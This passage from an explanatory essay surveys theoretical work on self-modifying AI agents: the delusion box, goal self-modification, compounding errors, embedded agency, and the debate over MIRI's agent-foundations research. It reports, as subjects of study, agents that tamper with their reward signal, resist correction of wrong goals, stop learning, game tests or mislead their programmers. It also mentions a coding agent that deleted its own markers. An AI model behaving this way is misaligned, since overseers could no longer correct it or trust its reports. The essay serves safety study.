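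The reward-seeking agent can behave exactly like the survival agent. Ring and Orseau show this for a simple case with only two possible programs. The original agent sets the box to show a reward of 1, while a "simpleton" always takes the same action and sets the box to show 0. The reward is 1 exactly when the original program is running, which is also when the survival agent gets its utility. The two agents therefore have the same preferences, and the reward-seeking agent's only goal is to prevent changes to its code.

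The argument covers an agent that already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau only expect that a learning agent would come to behave similarly. They call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. Still, the simple case shows how access to the world can remove the motive for self-improvement. An agent that already receives the highest reward has no use for a better program unless that program helps it survive, and every rewrite puts the reward at risk.

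Deciding whether to use the box is harder for the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents. The reward-seeking agent can fake its reward and still see the world, but these two have to replace their observations, so they can't see threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating before it uses the box.

One part of the agent was still outside the world, an infinitely fast computer that ran whatever program the environment returned but that the environment could not affect. Orseau and Ring moved this part into the world in 2012 with space-time embedded intelligence, which Fallenstein and Soares later simplified. In its most extreme version, the agent is only some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to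 be a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that it measures an agent's intelligence from the viewpoint of a superintelligent designer who selects a program to put into the world. The designer, rather than the agent, then reasons from outside the world.

### Three ways to value the future

An agent that can rewrite its own goals might give itself easier ones. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, shows that whether the agent does so depends on how it values its future. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface, where a bug lets a certain command replace the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score.

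Let h′ be the history after the agent's next action and the environment's response, and π′ the policy that the action selects for the next step. One way to value an action a after the history h is

Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γ · Q(h′, π′(h′)) ]

Here u is the agent's present utility function and E is the average over possible responses. The agent multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, a number below 1, for each step the reward is delayed.

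Everitt and colleagues call an agent that uses this formula realistic. A realistic agent predicts that its new policy will choose its later actions, but it judges the results by its present goals. The chess agent would foresee that it would lose its games if it became happy with any position, so it would not enter the command.

A hedonistic agent uses the new utility function in place of u. That function gives every future after the command the maximum value, so the agent enters the command. An ignorant agent keeps u but uses its old policy in place of π′, because it does not account for the change in its later actions. The command seems to make no difference, and the agent may enter it by accident. Everitt and colleagues note that agents built on the assumption that nothing can affect them are typically ignorant in this sense.

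A 2016 proof shows that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it changes to will also act optimally by its original goals. Suppose the agent chose a successor that would act worse after some observation that might really occur. That choice would have a lower expected value than keeping the present policy, which contradicts the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. The same reasoning applies to each later successor's choice. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, needed the agent to modify itself only for a strict gain. The 2016 proof also allows it to choose between equally good options, such as a faster program that behaves in the same way.

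The theorem has drawbacks even if all its assumptions hold. An agent that protects its goals will also resist correction if its designers specified them wrongly. An agent that is supposed to learn its goals gradually may rewrite itself to stop learning. The chess agent will not change its goals, but the theorem does not rule out that it makes the chess program report a win, so the delusion box is still a problem.

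### When small mistakes compound

The theorem also requires the agent to choose perfectly. Everitt and colleagues defend this assumption by suggesting that agents approach perfect rationality as they become more intelligent. If so, an almost perfect agent should be almost harmless. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) tested this by keeping the model but making the agent imperfect in four ways. For each, they calculated the most the agent could lose compared with a perfect one.

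Each step gives a utility between 0 and 1, so the best possible total is 1/(1 − γ). In the examples below, γ is 0.9, which makes this total 10, and the error ε is 0.01.

| Imperfection | Greatest possible loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions up to ε worse than the best | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)) at step t | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |
| Utility function wrong by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 |
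| Probabilities of the next observation wrong by up to ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 1.65 |
| Discounts by γ when the correct factor is γ* | about (2γ*^k − 1)/(1−γ*), with k = −1/log₂ γ | 87 out of 100, if γ* is 0.99 |

Only the bound for imperfect choices grows with time. An agent with wrong goals or beliefs still chooses perfectly by its own standards. It would judge a successor that departed from those standards to be worse, so being able to modify itself doesn't increase its loss. The loss can still be very large. The impatient agent in the last row halves the value of a reward every k steps, where k is less than 7, so it may give up almost all reward after the first few steps.

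We can see how imperfect choices compound in a world where the agent gets 1 for each step of useful work and 0 for each step of idleness. Suppose that the agent picks a successor that will start a chain of versions. The versions in this chain work until step 66 and do nothing afterwards. From the start, the lost work is worth only 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096. This is less than ε, so the agent may make this choice. The same loss grows as it gets closer:

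| Step | Useful steps left | Loss from this step on, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 0.0096 |
| 21 | 46 | 0.079 |
| 41 | 26 | 0.65 |
| 61 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 67 | 0 | 10 |

The general proof uses the same reasoning. A loss of δ at step t counts as γ^(t−1) × δ at the start. The first choice can lose at most ε, so δ can be at most ε/γ^(t−1). Making the agent more accurate, with ε a thousand times smaller, only delays the point where total loss becomes possible from step 67 to step 133. For a more patient agent, with γ at 0.99 and ε still at 0.01, total loss cannot happen before step 918.

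The result depends heavily on which versions of the agent must choose within ε of the best. An agent that cannot modify itself must do so at every step, so it could never permanently stop working. When self-modification is possible, the theorem requires only the original agent to choose that well at the start. If every successor also had to do so when it took control, the loss could never exceed ε at any step. The theorem therefore describes agents that may hand control to a less careful version of themselves, which is a real possibility for a system that can rewrite how it makes decisions.

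Tětek and colleagues calculated worst cases and do not claim that every such agent would deteriorate like this. Their agent can change itself in any way at any time, and nobody outside can correct it. In a real environment, someone would probably notice at step 67 that the work had stopped. But their analysis shows that an agent can start arbitrarily close to perfect and still become useless, so the 2016 theorem depends on perfect choice in a way that it does not depend on perfect knowledge.

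### Alexei and Emmy

Tětek and colleagues' agent still stands outside its environment and modifies itself only through special actions. They say it is unclear what would count as self-modification without a boundary between the agent and the world. Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to illustrate the difference between an agent outside its world and one inside it. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own brain, because the game cannot affect it. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and it may contain copies of her. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei, and nobody has an equally good theory of agents like Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant divide the missing theory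 into four overlapping areas.

Decision theory is about how Emmy can compare her options. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and choose the press with the best result, but Emmy's choice is itself a fact about her world, and she has to reason about actions that she will not take. If she is certain that she will not take an action, she assigns it probability 0, and the usual formula for its expected result divides 0 by 0.

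Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that knows its own program and can take either $5 or $10. It takes the $5 if it can prove that this leads to more money, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose it finds a proof that if it takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing. It then takes the $5. The claim about the $10 is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. By Löb's theorem, this circular argument is enough for an actual proof to exist, so an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5. An agent deciding whether to rewrite itself could make the same mistake. It would prove that if it rewrites itself it gains nothing, and this would be true because it never rewrites itself.

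Embedded world-models are models of the world that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world. Emmy cannot store an exact model of everything around her, let alone one that also contains her. So the true world is not among her hypotheses, and her beliefs may swing back and forth forever, or she may get causes wrong. Even if she knew the exact laws of physics, she could not calculate most of their consequences. Yet to judge a rewrite of herself, she has to predict what the new version will do in this world for years.

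Robust delegation is about making successors that do what the original agent wanted. Its problems include the Löbian obstacle and Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become unreliable when people or programs optimise for it. If Emmy tests 1,000 equally good possible successors, and luck typically moves a score by 2 points, the best score will be about 6.5 points too high. More careful statistics can correct for this, but not for a candidate that does well only under test conditions or one that manipulates the test.

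Demski and Garrabrant also describe a partial answer to the delusion box and credit it to Daniel Dewey. His agent judges each plan by applying its current utility function to the predicted outcome, instead of trying to maximise a signal it will receive later. A plan to tamper with the signal then scores badly, much as the realistic agent rejects the command to change its goals. But someone still has to write the right utility function. An agent that has to satisfy human preferences may find it easiest to change those preferences with a drug.

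Subsystem alignment is about the agent's parts. Emmy might improve herself by searching for a better planner, and a powerful enough search could find one that pursues a goal of its own. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to evolution, which selected organisms for reproduction and produced people who want many other things. Testing the new planner may not help much. Suppose a program must always print 1, and a single 0 would be a disaster. Some programs print 1 for a very long time before they print 0. If the tester knows only the program's length, the number of 1s needed to rule out a later 0 grows faster with that length than any computable function. Being able to read and understand the code would make the problem much easier.

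### Universal agents that predict themselves

More recent work tries to turn AIXI into an agent more like Emmy. The simplest method is to let AIXI predict its own actions as well as its observations, using the same kind of hypotheses for both. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. They note that theorists had usually assumed joint AIXI would fail, but had not proved it.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it chose. They prove that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never learns to expect that the next reward will match the action. It fails because an uncomputable process chooses the actions, so none of the predictor's hypotheses describes them correctly. But the proof uses a sequence chosen to make the predictor fail, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one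 like it. The predictor's probabilities also add up to less than 1, because some of its hypothetical programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the predictor learn this environment and every other deterministic one.

Reflective AIXI, from 2015, avoids the mismatch between the agent and its hypotheses. It uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle can answer questions about machines that use that same oracle, and it answers at random where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. For example, two rock-paper-scissors players who could each predict the other's move would face a paradox, which disappears if both choose at random. The agent and its environment can both use the oracle, so they are now the same kind of machine.

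Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build on this work in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents form beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, its way of learning and any other agents. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions become accurate even when every agent in that universe keeps learning and changing. They use a construction based on reflective oracles to show that their ideal agent's hypotheses include the true universe.

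An agent that predicts itself can also learn about others from its own behaviour. Suppose two copies of an agent must each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. An agent that treats its own choice as separate from the world will defect, because defecting scores more whatever the other does. An embedded agent that knows the other is its copy expects both to choose alike, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a preference for short programs favours such connections between an agent's behaviour and that of others. If an agent's program takes a million bits, describing two copies of it in a universe takes little more than a million, whereas describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about two million. A successor usually shares most of its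 program with its predecessor, so a self-improving agent could use the same reasoning to predict what its successor will do.

Meulemans and colleagues point out that a perfect version of these agents would gain nothing from further reasoning, because its predictions would already be as good as its observations allow. But much of a real system's self-improvement would consist of reasoning better from the same observations. Wyeth and Hutter call unlimited computing power a serious limitation of reflective AIXI for this reason, and say it is not clear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement.

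### Failures found and failures built in

AIXI's separation from the world may have concealed problems that every real agent has, which theorists exposed by removing that separation. Alternatively, theorists may have created the problems by taking an agent designed to be outside the world and forcing it in. An agent designed from the start as part of its environment might never have had them. A useful way to decide between these readings is to make the agent weaker and see whether the problems remain.

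Input tampering remains possible without a universal prior or unlimited computing power, because it requires only that an agent can affect the signal by which it judges success and can search well enough to find out how. The agent that deleted the markers had neither. Ring and Orseau's model exposed this problem, although the 91% threshold and the exact match with a survival agent are specific to that model. The compounding losses that Tětek and colleagues found are even clearer evidence against the second reading, because they appear only when the agent is less than perfect, so the idealisation had hidden them.

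Other failures come from the starting assumptions and disappear when those assumptions change. An agent that always leaves some probability that it will take the $10 never divides by 0, and one that does not act on proofs about itself cannot find the circular proof. Joint AIXI has trouble with the copied reward because its actions are uncomputable, but the actions of any machine people could build are computable.

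Demski and Garrabrant do not expect real systems to fail because they are "bad at counterfactuals", and they acknowledge that evolution produced human brains without solving any of these puzzles. They compare themselves to a computer scientist who studies a program too slow to run to understand something that also matters for faster programs. But they concede that what makes a model impossible to run sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing it should explain. The $5 problem shows that a standard theory of choice fails when an agent knows too much about itself. Anyone who wants to prove that a self-modifying system is safe needs a theory without this fault, but the fault is little evidence of what a system without such a proof will do.

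## The dispute over whether research on idealised agents is informative

In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that makes grants for AI safety, had to decide how much of this theory to fund. Much of the work on agents that trust their successors came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Daniel Dewey led the foundation's work on technical AI safety and had proposed the partial answer to the delusion box. He gave his view of MIRI's programme in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017).

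### Dewey's assessment

According to Dewey, highly reliable agent design (HRAD) is an attempt to describe the basic aspects of reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. He listed four areas: how an agent should form beliefs about a physical world that contains it, how it should decide when other agents can copy or predict it, what probabilities it should give to mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, and how it can rely on a more powerful agent without simulating it. Together, the answers would describe an ideal agent, perhaps an improved AIXI, without regard to efficiency.

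Dewey and his colleagues spent over 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for this research, but found the results unconvincing. He fell back on a simple version:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people will be unable to intervene in many such systems once they are capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
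3. Even minor mistakes are likely to give the system aims that lead to catastrophe.
4. Designers should therefore start by working out such a description.

He agreed that the impact would be huge, that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic, and that AIXI is unsatisfying as a description of how an AI should reason. He also thought it would be very worrying to build advanced AI without some description of it that gave grounds for confidence. But he doubted that HRAD would provide such a description.

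Dewey's main reason was that he knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a fault in it. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker kind of usefulness. A neural network that learns to predict its inputs may, in theory, approximate AIXI's method of prediction, though knowing this might not help anyone foresee how the network will fail.

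Dewey also gave weight to the lack of interest among AI researchers. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and the foundation's technical advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers. The foundation concluded from the reviews that HRAD had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work, though some reviewers found Fallenstein and Kumar's self-replacing system novel and impressive. Dewey knew that a lack of interest could be misleading evidence, since few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he considered a significant advance in philosophy.

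Dewey put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at about 25%, largely because advanced AI might look very different from the systems of 2017. Allowing for HRAD's lack of advocates, he thought it about 20% likely that a mature HRAD would significantly help people build safe AI if they did little other research on the problem. But he was about 75% confident that other research was more promising, which lowered his estimate to about 10%, the figure he thought should guide decisions. These numbers are judgements, and he expected parts of his assessment to prove mistaken.

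The alternative he preferred was "learning to reason from humans", which he took largely from Paul Christiano's writings. Designers would train a system directly on steps of reasoning that people demonstrate or approve of. The system would consult people more often in unfamiliar situations or when it was unsure of their approval. It could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. Christiano argued that the system would not need a perfect understanding of people, because even a vague one is enough to know that they do not want it to kill them. A system that starts anywhere near the right answer will ask what to do and avoid manipulating anyone, and so will gradually get closer.

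MIRI and Dewey therefore disagreed partly about where the missing knowledge would come from. MIRI wanted to work it out before anyone built the system, whereas Dewey expected much of it to come from people and from the failures of earlier systems. He conceded that some failures might appear only in an already very capable system. Even with a 10% chance, he wanted some HRAD research to continue, especially as few others would fund it. He thought MIRI was about the right size, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

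### Soares's reply and the discussion

Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, called this a decent summary but changed the third premise. In his reply to Dewey, he wrote that some mistakes look small early in a design and later make the system extremely hard to direct. He compared them to the decision by the designers of the programming language C, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. If that character is missing, a program may read or write past the end of the text, and attackers still exploit such errors.

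Soares did not expect the code of an advanced AI to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working. He thought it also likely that developers would see that the system had the wrong aims but be unable to correct them. This view makes the argument more plausible but less urgent, since developers who can see the fault can at least decide not to release the system.

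Dewey had presented HRAD as protection against problems that nobody can foresee, but Soares put less emphasis on this. MIRI had particular failures in mind, such as a system that misleads its programmers because it expects their false beliefs to help it achieve its goal. But it did not match each theoretical problem with one failure. Any system that reasons about the physical world will be unsure of facts it has not had time to calculate, so a theory of such uncertainty should help with many failures.

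As for the lack of a precedent, Soares said that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He gave the work of Claude Shannon, Turing and Thomas Bayes as better examples of useful basic theory. This answer is only partly convincing, because HRAD had produced nothing that engineers could use as they use Shannon's theory. That theory gives the highest rate at which a noisy line can carry data reliably, so if a code reaches 90% of that rate, engineers know that no other code can improve on it by more than a ninth.

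A commenter called Kaj suggested a more modest aim for HRAD by comparing it with temporal logic. Programs that run at the same time and share data often overwrite each other's work or wait for each other forever. Temporal logic lets designers state a requirement such as "a process that wants a resource will eventually get it" and check a design against it, but it does not cover the program's speed or what appears on the screen. If HRAD produced requirements of this kind, Dewey's doubts about complete descriptions of AI systems would not apply to them.

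Another commenter objected that HRAD researchers had no way to learn from experiments, but Dewey thought they could have one. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, has to estimate the results of calculations that are too long to finish. Researchers could test whether a theory of uncertainty about calculations helps them understand how such a program fails.

Others questioned the comparison with learning from humans. One commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because it had received at most a tenth as much public discussion. Christiano replied that he was already writing code that people could criticise, and that MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems. The commenter also noted that all four of the foundation's technical advisers, including Christiano, either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Dewey had said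 the advisers' assessment was probably his biggest piece of evidence about researchers' lack of interest. That evidence was therefore less independent than it looked. But Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach and knew it better than almost anyone outside the institute.

### Chess on an unlimited computer

HRAD research deliberately ignores efficiency. In *Unbounded analysis*, Yudkowsky explains the method through the history of computer chess. In 1836 the writer Edgar Allan Poe examined the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside. But he also claimed to show that no machine could play chess. He argued that each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess both players can choose among many moves.

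In 1950 Shannon described a program that would play perfectly on a large enough computer. It gives each finished game a value V of 1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins, and then works backwards:

V(position) = the highest V among the next positions, if it is White's turn

V(position) = the lowest V among the next positions, if it is Black's turn

Suppose White has two possible moves. The first lets Black choose between a line that White wins and a line that Black wins, so it is worth −1. The second leads to a draw whatever Black does, so it is worth 0, and White should play it. The calculation would eventually end, because the game is a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. But Shannon estimated about 10¹²⁰ possible games, so no real computer could finish the calculation. The program is still a counterexample to Poe's claim, because it consists only of fixed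 steps.

The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later. Real programs stop the search early and estimate the value of a position, for example by counting the pieces. They also skip lines that cannot affect the choice. If White already has a move worth 0, the program can stop examining another move as soon as it finds a reply that makes that move worth −1. Shannon's ideal program was useful because engineers could restore the limits on time and memory one at a time and work out how much each shortcut might weaken the program's play.

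Yudkowsky infers that someone who cannot describe a program for a task, even for an unlimited computer, does not understand what work the task requires. More efficient code will not help that person. The logic is sound, because a program that works on a small computer also works on a larger one. But a task can remain unsolved on an unlimited computer because information is missing, as it was for Mahoney's sealed program. This difficulty is easy to miss in chess, where the rules determine all the answers.

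Machine learning weakens this inference further. Programmers can write a procedure that trains a neural network to recognise faces, but they cannot write down the rule that the network learns from the examples. So a researcher who fails to write a program for a task may have a confused idea of it, or the task may be one that nobody can program without a large set of examples.

Removing an agent's limits can also remove the problem being studied. Yudkowsky gives the example of a parent agent with enough computing power to simulate its successor exactly. The parent can foresee every action and its consequences, so it needs no general reason to trust the successor. But it has to be larger than the successor to simulate it, so an agent that relied on simulation could approve only weaker versions of itself.

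He recommends stating what the simplification lost and making it a new requirement. In this case, the parent must judge the successor without knowing exactly what it will do. That requirement led to agents that search for proofs, and so to the Löbian obstacle. He concedes that the obstacle may come from using formal logic, and says that anyone who thinks so should show how reasoning with probabilities avoids it.

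A theorist can also avoid a problem by giving it a symbol. For example, they might add a term to an agent's utility for everything that could happen to its hardware, without saying how to calculate that term. The U∗ in Fallenstein and Soares's formula, which stands for the value of a breakdown, comes close to this.

One reason Yudkowsky worked on paper was that no AI system could reason freely about changing itself, so he had no system to experiment on. According to a note on his essay, "current" AI in the text means systems from about a decade ago. Researchers can now test some ideas about self-modification on systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, but they still cannot safely experiment on an agent far more capable than themselves.

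### A cannonball on an airless Earth

MIRI's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), also by Yudkowsky, defends the research with an analogy. It is set in a world that has aeroplanes but no calculus or theory of gravity. Alfonso thinks a pilot could reach the Moon by pointing a craft at it and steering. Beth studies how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could plan a real Moon landing would find her problem easy. Nobody in their world can solve it, so nobody is ready to plan a landing.

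The problem has a short answer in our world. At the right speed, the ground curves away as fast as the ball falls. With g for the acceleration due to gravity and R for the Earth's radius, this speed is

v = √(gR) ≈ √(9.8 × 6,400,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second

Near the ground, air resistance would quickly slow or destroy a real cannonball. But a rocket can climb above most of the air, where the formula is very accurate if it uses the larger radius and weaker gravity at that height. People can also measure the remaining resistance and correct for it. The simple model is informative because they know what it leaves out and how to account for it.

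Alfonso accuses Beth of seeking mathematical certainty about rockets. She answers that a theorem about an airless Earth could never provide it. She wants to raise the chance of reaching the Moon, which is roughly zero while nobody understands trajectories. She also argues that real-world complications are unlikely to make the journey easier. This is reasonable for her rocket, but complications can make other problems easier. For example, air makes it harder to reach orbit but lets a capsule land by parachute. Similarly, the agent in the procrastination paradox would press its button if it knew that its battery would run out.

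The post *An extended rocket alignment analogy* accepts that Newton's mechanics would help someone plan a Moon landing but adds that it would not be enough, because engineers had many other problems to solve. The dialogue also relies on hindsight, since its readers know that a simple theory of orbits exists, whereas nobody knows whether there is a comparable theory of intelligence.

Philosophers of science have described several ways a model that leaves out most of the world can support a claim about it. Michael Weisberg calls a simplification Galilean idealisation when scientists make it because the full problem is too hard and expect to remove it as their methods improve. The cannonball and Shannon's chess program fit this definition. AIXI fits it less well, because nobody has found a series of corrections that leads from AIXI to a neural network.

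Uskali Mäki compares models with laboratory experiments, since a theorist assumes away every other influence to see what one factor does by itself. The tiling agent isolates the effect of formal proof on trust in this way. Such a result supports a claim about the world if the factor works in much the same way when the other influences are present. For the Löbian obstacle, this holds only if real agents also choose their successors by proof.

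Robert Sugden argues that some models describe imaginary worlds, and that people draw conclusions from them about the real world as they might from one city about another. In one of his examples, Thomas Schelling's checkerboard, pieces of two colours move if too few of their neighbours match them. Even a mild preference for matching neighbours produces separate neighbourhoods. This gives people a reason to suspect that such preferences also cause segregation in real cities, to the extent that the checkerboard is a believable case of the same kind. An agent that can alter its own inputs is believable in this sense because real programs can do it too, but an agent that considers every computable universe is much less believable.

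### Momentum or fitness

These accounts leave open whether intelligence has a simple theory at all. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this question in 2018 under the name "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality* summarises this as a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. A ball's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and so is a planet's. No such formula gives the fitness of a beetle, which depends on its body, its predators, the climate and many other things, and a trait that helps in one forest may be harmful in the next. Ngo was sceptical of this mindset and thought his doubts about MIRI's research were closely connected to it.

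Some people who valued the research replied that they did not hold this view. They thought a theory of rationality could be useful even if rationality was as messy as fitness. Biologists understand much more because of the theory of natural selection, though they cannot calculate the fitness of a particular animal. Sceptics answered that better mathematics of what makes particular animals fit has had little practical effect. According to the summary, people also disagree about what the dispute is about.

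The argument was still going on in 2026. A commenter on Ngo's history of AI alignment research, *What just happened?* (2026), wrote that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those of physics, so any such theory would need absurd simplifications. Someone replied by asking whether the commenter would have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. People who do not understand something often cannot tell whether it is complicated or only looks complicated, which is a good reason not to rule out a simple theory. Newton's and Darwin's successes are weaker evidence that one exists, because such examples leave out the fields where people searched for a simple theory and never found one.

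Another commenter defended Aristotle's physics, which people often cite as an example of confusion before Newton. Aristotle described objects moving through air or water near the Earth's surface, and the commenter argued that his account is a correct approximation there. For example, a stone does sink faster than a leaf. Newton's theory became far more general by leaving out the surrounding fluid, but predicting how a leaf will fall requires including the fluid's effects.

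Issa Rice and David Manheim tried to make the debate clearer in 2022 by separating four arguments for HRAD. Each depends on something different:

| Argument | How the research would help | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some results prove useful in ways that nobody planned | Whether other research would yield more for the same effort |
| Deconfusion | Researchers understand agents better and so make better decisions | Whether ideas about ideal agents carry over to real systems |
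| Precise specification | Designers build a safe AI from the theory | Whether an exact theory is possible, and arrives in time |
| Prediction | The theory shows how very capable systems will behave | Whether systems get closer to the ideal as they improve |

This division explains why Dewey and Soares sometimes talked past each other. Dewey wanted to see axioms applied to a working AI system, and the lack of any example counts most against precise specification. Soares mainly defended deconfusion, which should produce better questions and better designs before any direct application. But this makes deconfusion hard to test, since researchers can feel less confused without getting any better at building or checking AI. Ngo's question matters most for precise specification, because designers cannot build a system from a theory as loose as the theory of fitness.

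The evidence is mixed on whether research on idealised agents predicts how real systems behave. Ring and Orseau's work on the delusion box anticipated the coding agent that deleted its own markers, though an experienced programmer might have expected this without any theory. Tětek and colleagues found that errors can compound, so an agent close to the ideal may not stay close to it. Theorists therefore need a separate argument that a more capable system will behave more like their model.

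### What became of the programme

Later events favoured Dewey and Christiano on one important point. Christiano had used "prosaic AGI" to mean an AI with general abilities built without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Later in his history, Ngo writes that progress since then has vindicated this idea. Learning from people also proved practical. OpenAI trained a language model called InstructGPT with human feedback, and raters preferred its answers to those of a model more than a hundred times larger.

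This success does not show whether Dewey's alternative is safe. He wanted systems to learn steps of reasoning that people approve of, but raters who compare answers may approve of a good answer that came from bad reasoning. Ngo also complains that the engineering work drifted away from the original arguments for safety, and that much of it was what someone who cared only about building more capable systems would have done.

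As Ngo understands it, MIRI thought making prosaic AGI safe was probably infeasible, and used this to justify trying to build an AI on its own theoretical foundations. That plan could work only if precise specification succeeded before others built advanced AI by simpler means. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it considered technical research very unlikely to solve the problem in time. This judgement was about the time available, so it leaves open whether the theory would have been informative with another fifty years of work.

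Ngo's views moved in the opposite direction. He now works on this research, which is more commonly called agent foundations, and thinks that MIRI and Christiano both overlooked a use for a theory of intelligence. They assumed it would mainly help people build a new kind of AI, while Ngo hopes to use it to make neural networks safe after engineers have built them without it. This answers Dewey's worry that advanced AI would not come from the theory, but it does not provide the example he asked for. Someone would still have to show that the theory explains or repairs a fault in a neural network better than ordinary testing does.

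People close to the research disagree about whether it is informative. In the discussion of Ngo's history, an early contributor to the theory of agents that cooperate using Löb's theorem wrote that the field has little connection to the safety of AI systems now in development. The contributor enjoys it as mathematics and philosophy but dislikes seeing it oversold. Another commenter had the impression that not much had come of it.

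Researchers still study idealised agents, though no longer mainly at MIRI. In 2025, Demski and colleagues wrote about trust, Wyeth and Hutter about joint AIXI, and Meulemans and colleagues about agents that predict themselves. *My research agenda and work* still divides most research on AI alignment into experiments on current systems and theory about idealised agents. It tries a different approach, using knowledge of the brain to predict what language models will be like once they have more human-like abilities.

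*An advent of thought* raises a doubt about deconfusion by claiming that people can only ever understand an infinitesimal part of thinking and that confusion will not go away. If so, researchers cannot wait until they understand intelligence before deciding what is safe to build. But they may not need to understand all of it. Newton could not explain why masses attract each other, and engineers still used his laws to plan the Moon landings.

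## A mind or a firm cut off from society

The engineers who used Newton's laws to reach the Moon belonged to a programme that employed about 400,000 people and bought its steel and slide rules from others. In many stories of self-improving AI, a single machine or a small group improves itself in private, without the help of such people, until it is far ahead of everyone else. The argument about whether anything could do this without the rest of society started with an imaginary company.

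### A company that improves its own tools

In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson described the company, UberTool, on a blog, and Yudkowsky replied there. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI's very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson begins with the fact that people use tools to improve other tools. Lathes help make better drills, which help make better lathes. If such a loop is short and strong, a whole set of tools can improve quickly. UberTool has found a promising set. It plans to sell a few minor patents, keep the main improvements secret, and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It intends to continue in private until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

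He thought that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly. He counted at most three in human history that were large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy. Douglas Engelbart came closest to UberTool's plan when he proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, video conferencing, email and linked documents. Yet these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

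Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have gained much from travelling forward in time to see a modern computer. A useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Competitors also copy each other, and a firm that needs inputs from others shares its gains with them. In "Dreams of Autarky", another piece in the collection, Hanson complained that people who imagine future technology tend to imagine self-sufficiency, although the long trend has been towards more trade and specialisation.

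That trend arises because the faster a firm improves at one thing, the more it loses by doing everything else itself. Suppose an UberTool engineer can spend an hour either writing software worth $1,000 or making screws that would cost $100 to buy. Each hour spent on screws loses the company $900. If its software improves until an hour of writing it is worth $5,000, the loss rises to $4,900. Hanson asked why anyone who rejects UberTool's plan should accept the same story about a small team of AI minds.

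### A mouse that raises its user's IQ

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed, but thought that part of the reason would not apply to an AI. He borrowed a number from nuclear physics, k, which is the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. In self-improvement, k measures how much further improvement each improvement brings. If the first gain is g and k is below 1, the total gain is

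g + gk + gk² + … = g / (1 − k)

His example, like Yampolskiy's, is a program that speeds up other programs and is run on its own code. With a first gain of 20% and k at 0.2, the total rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

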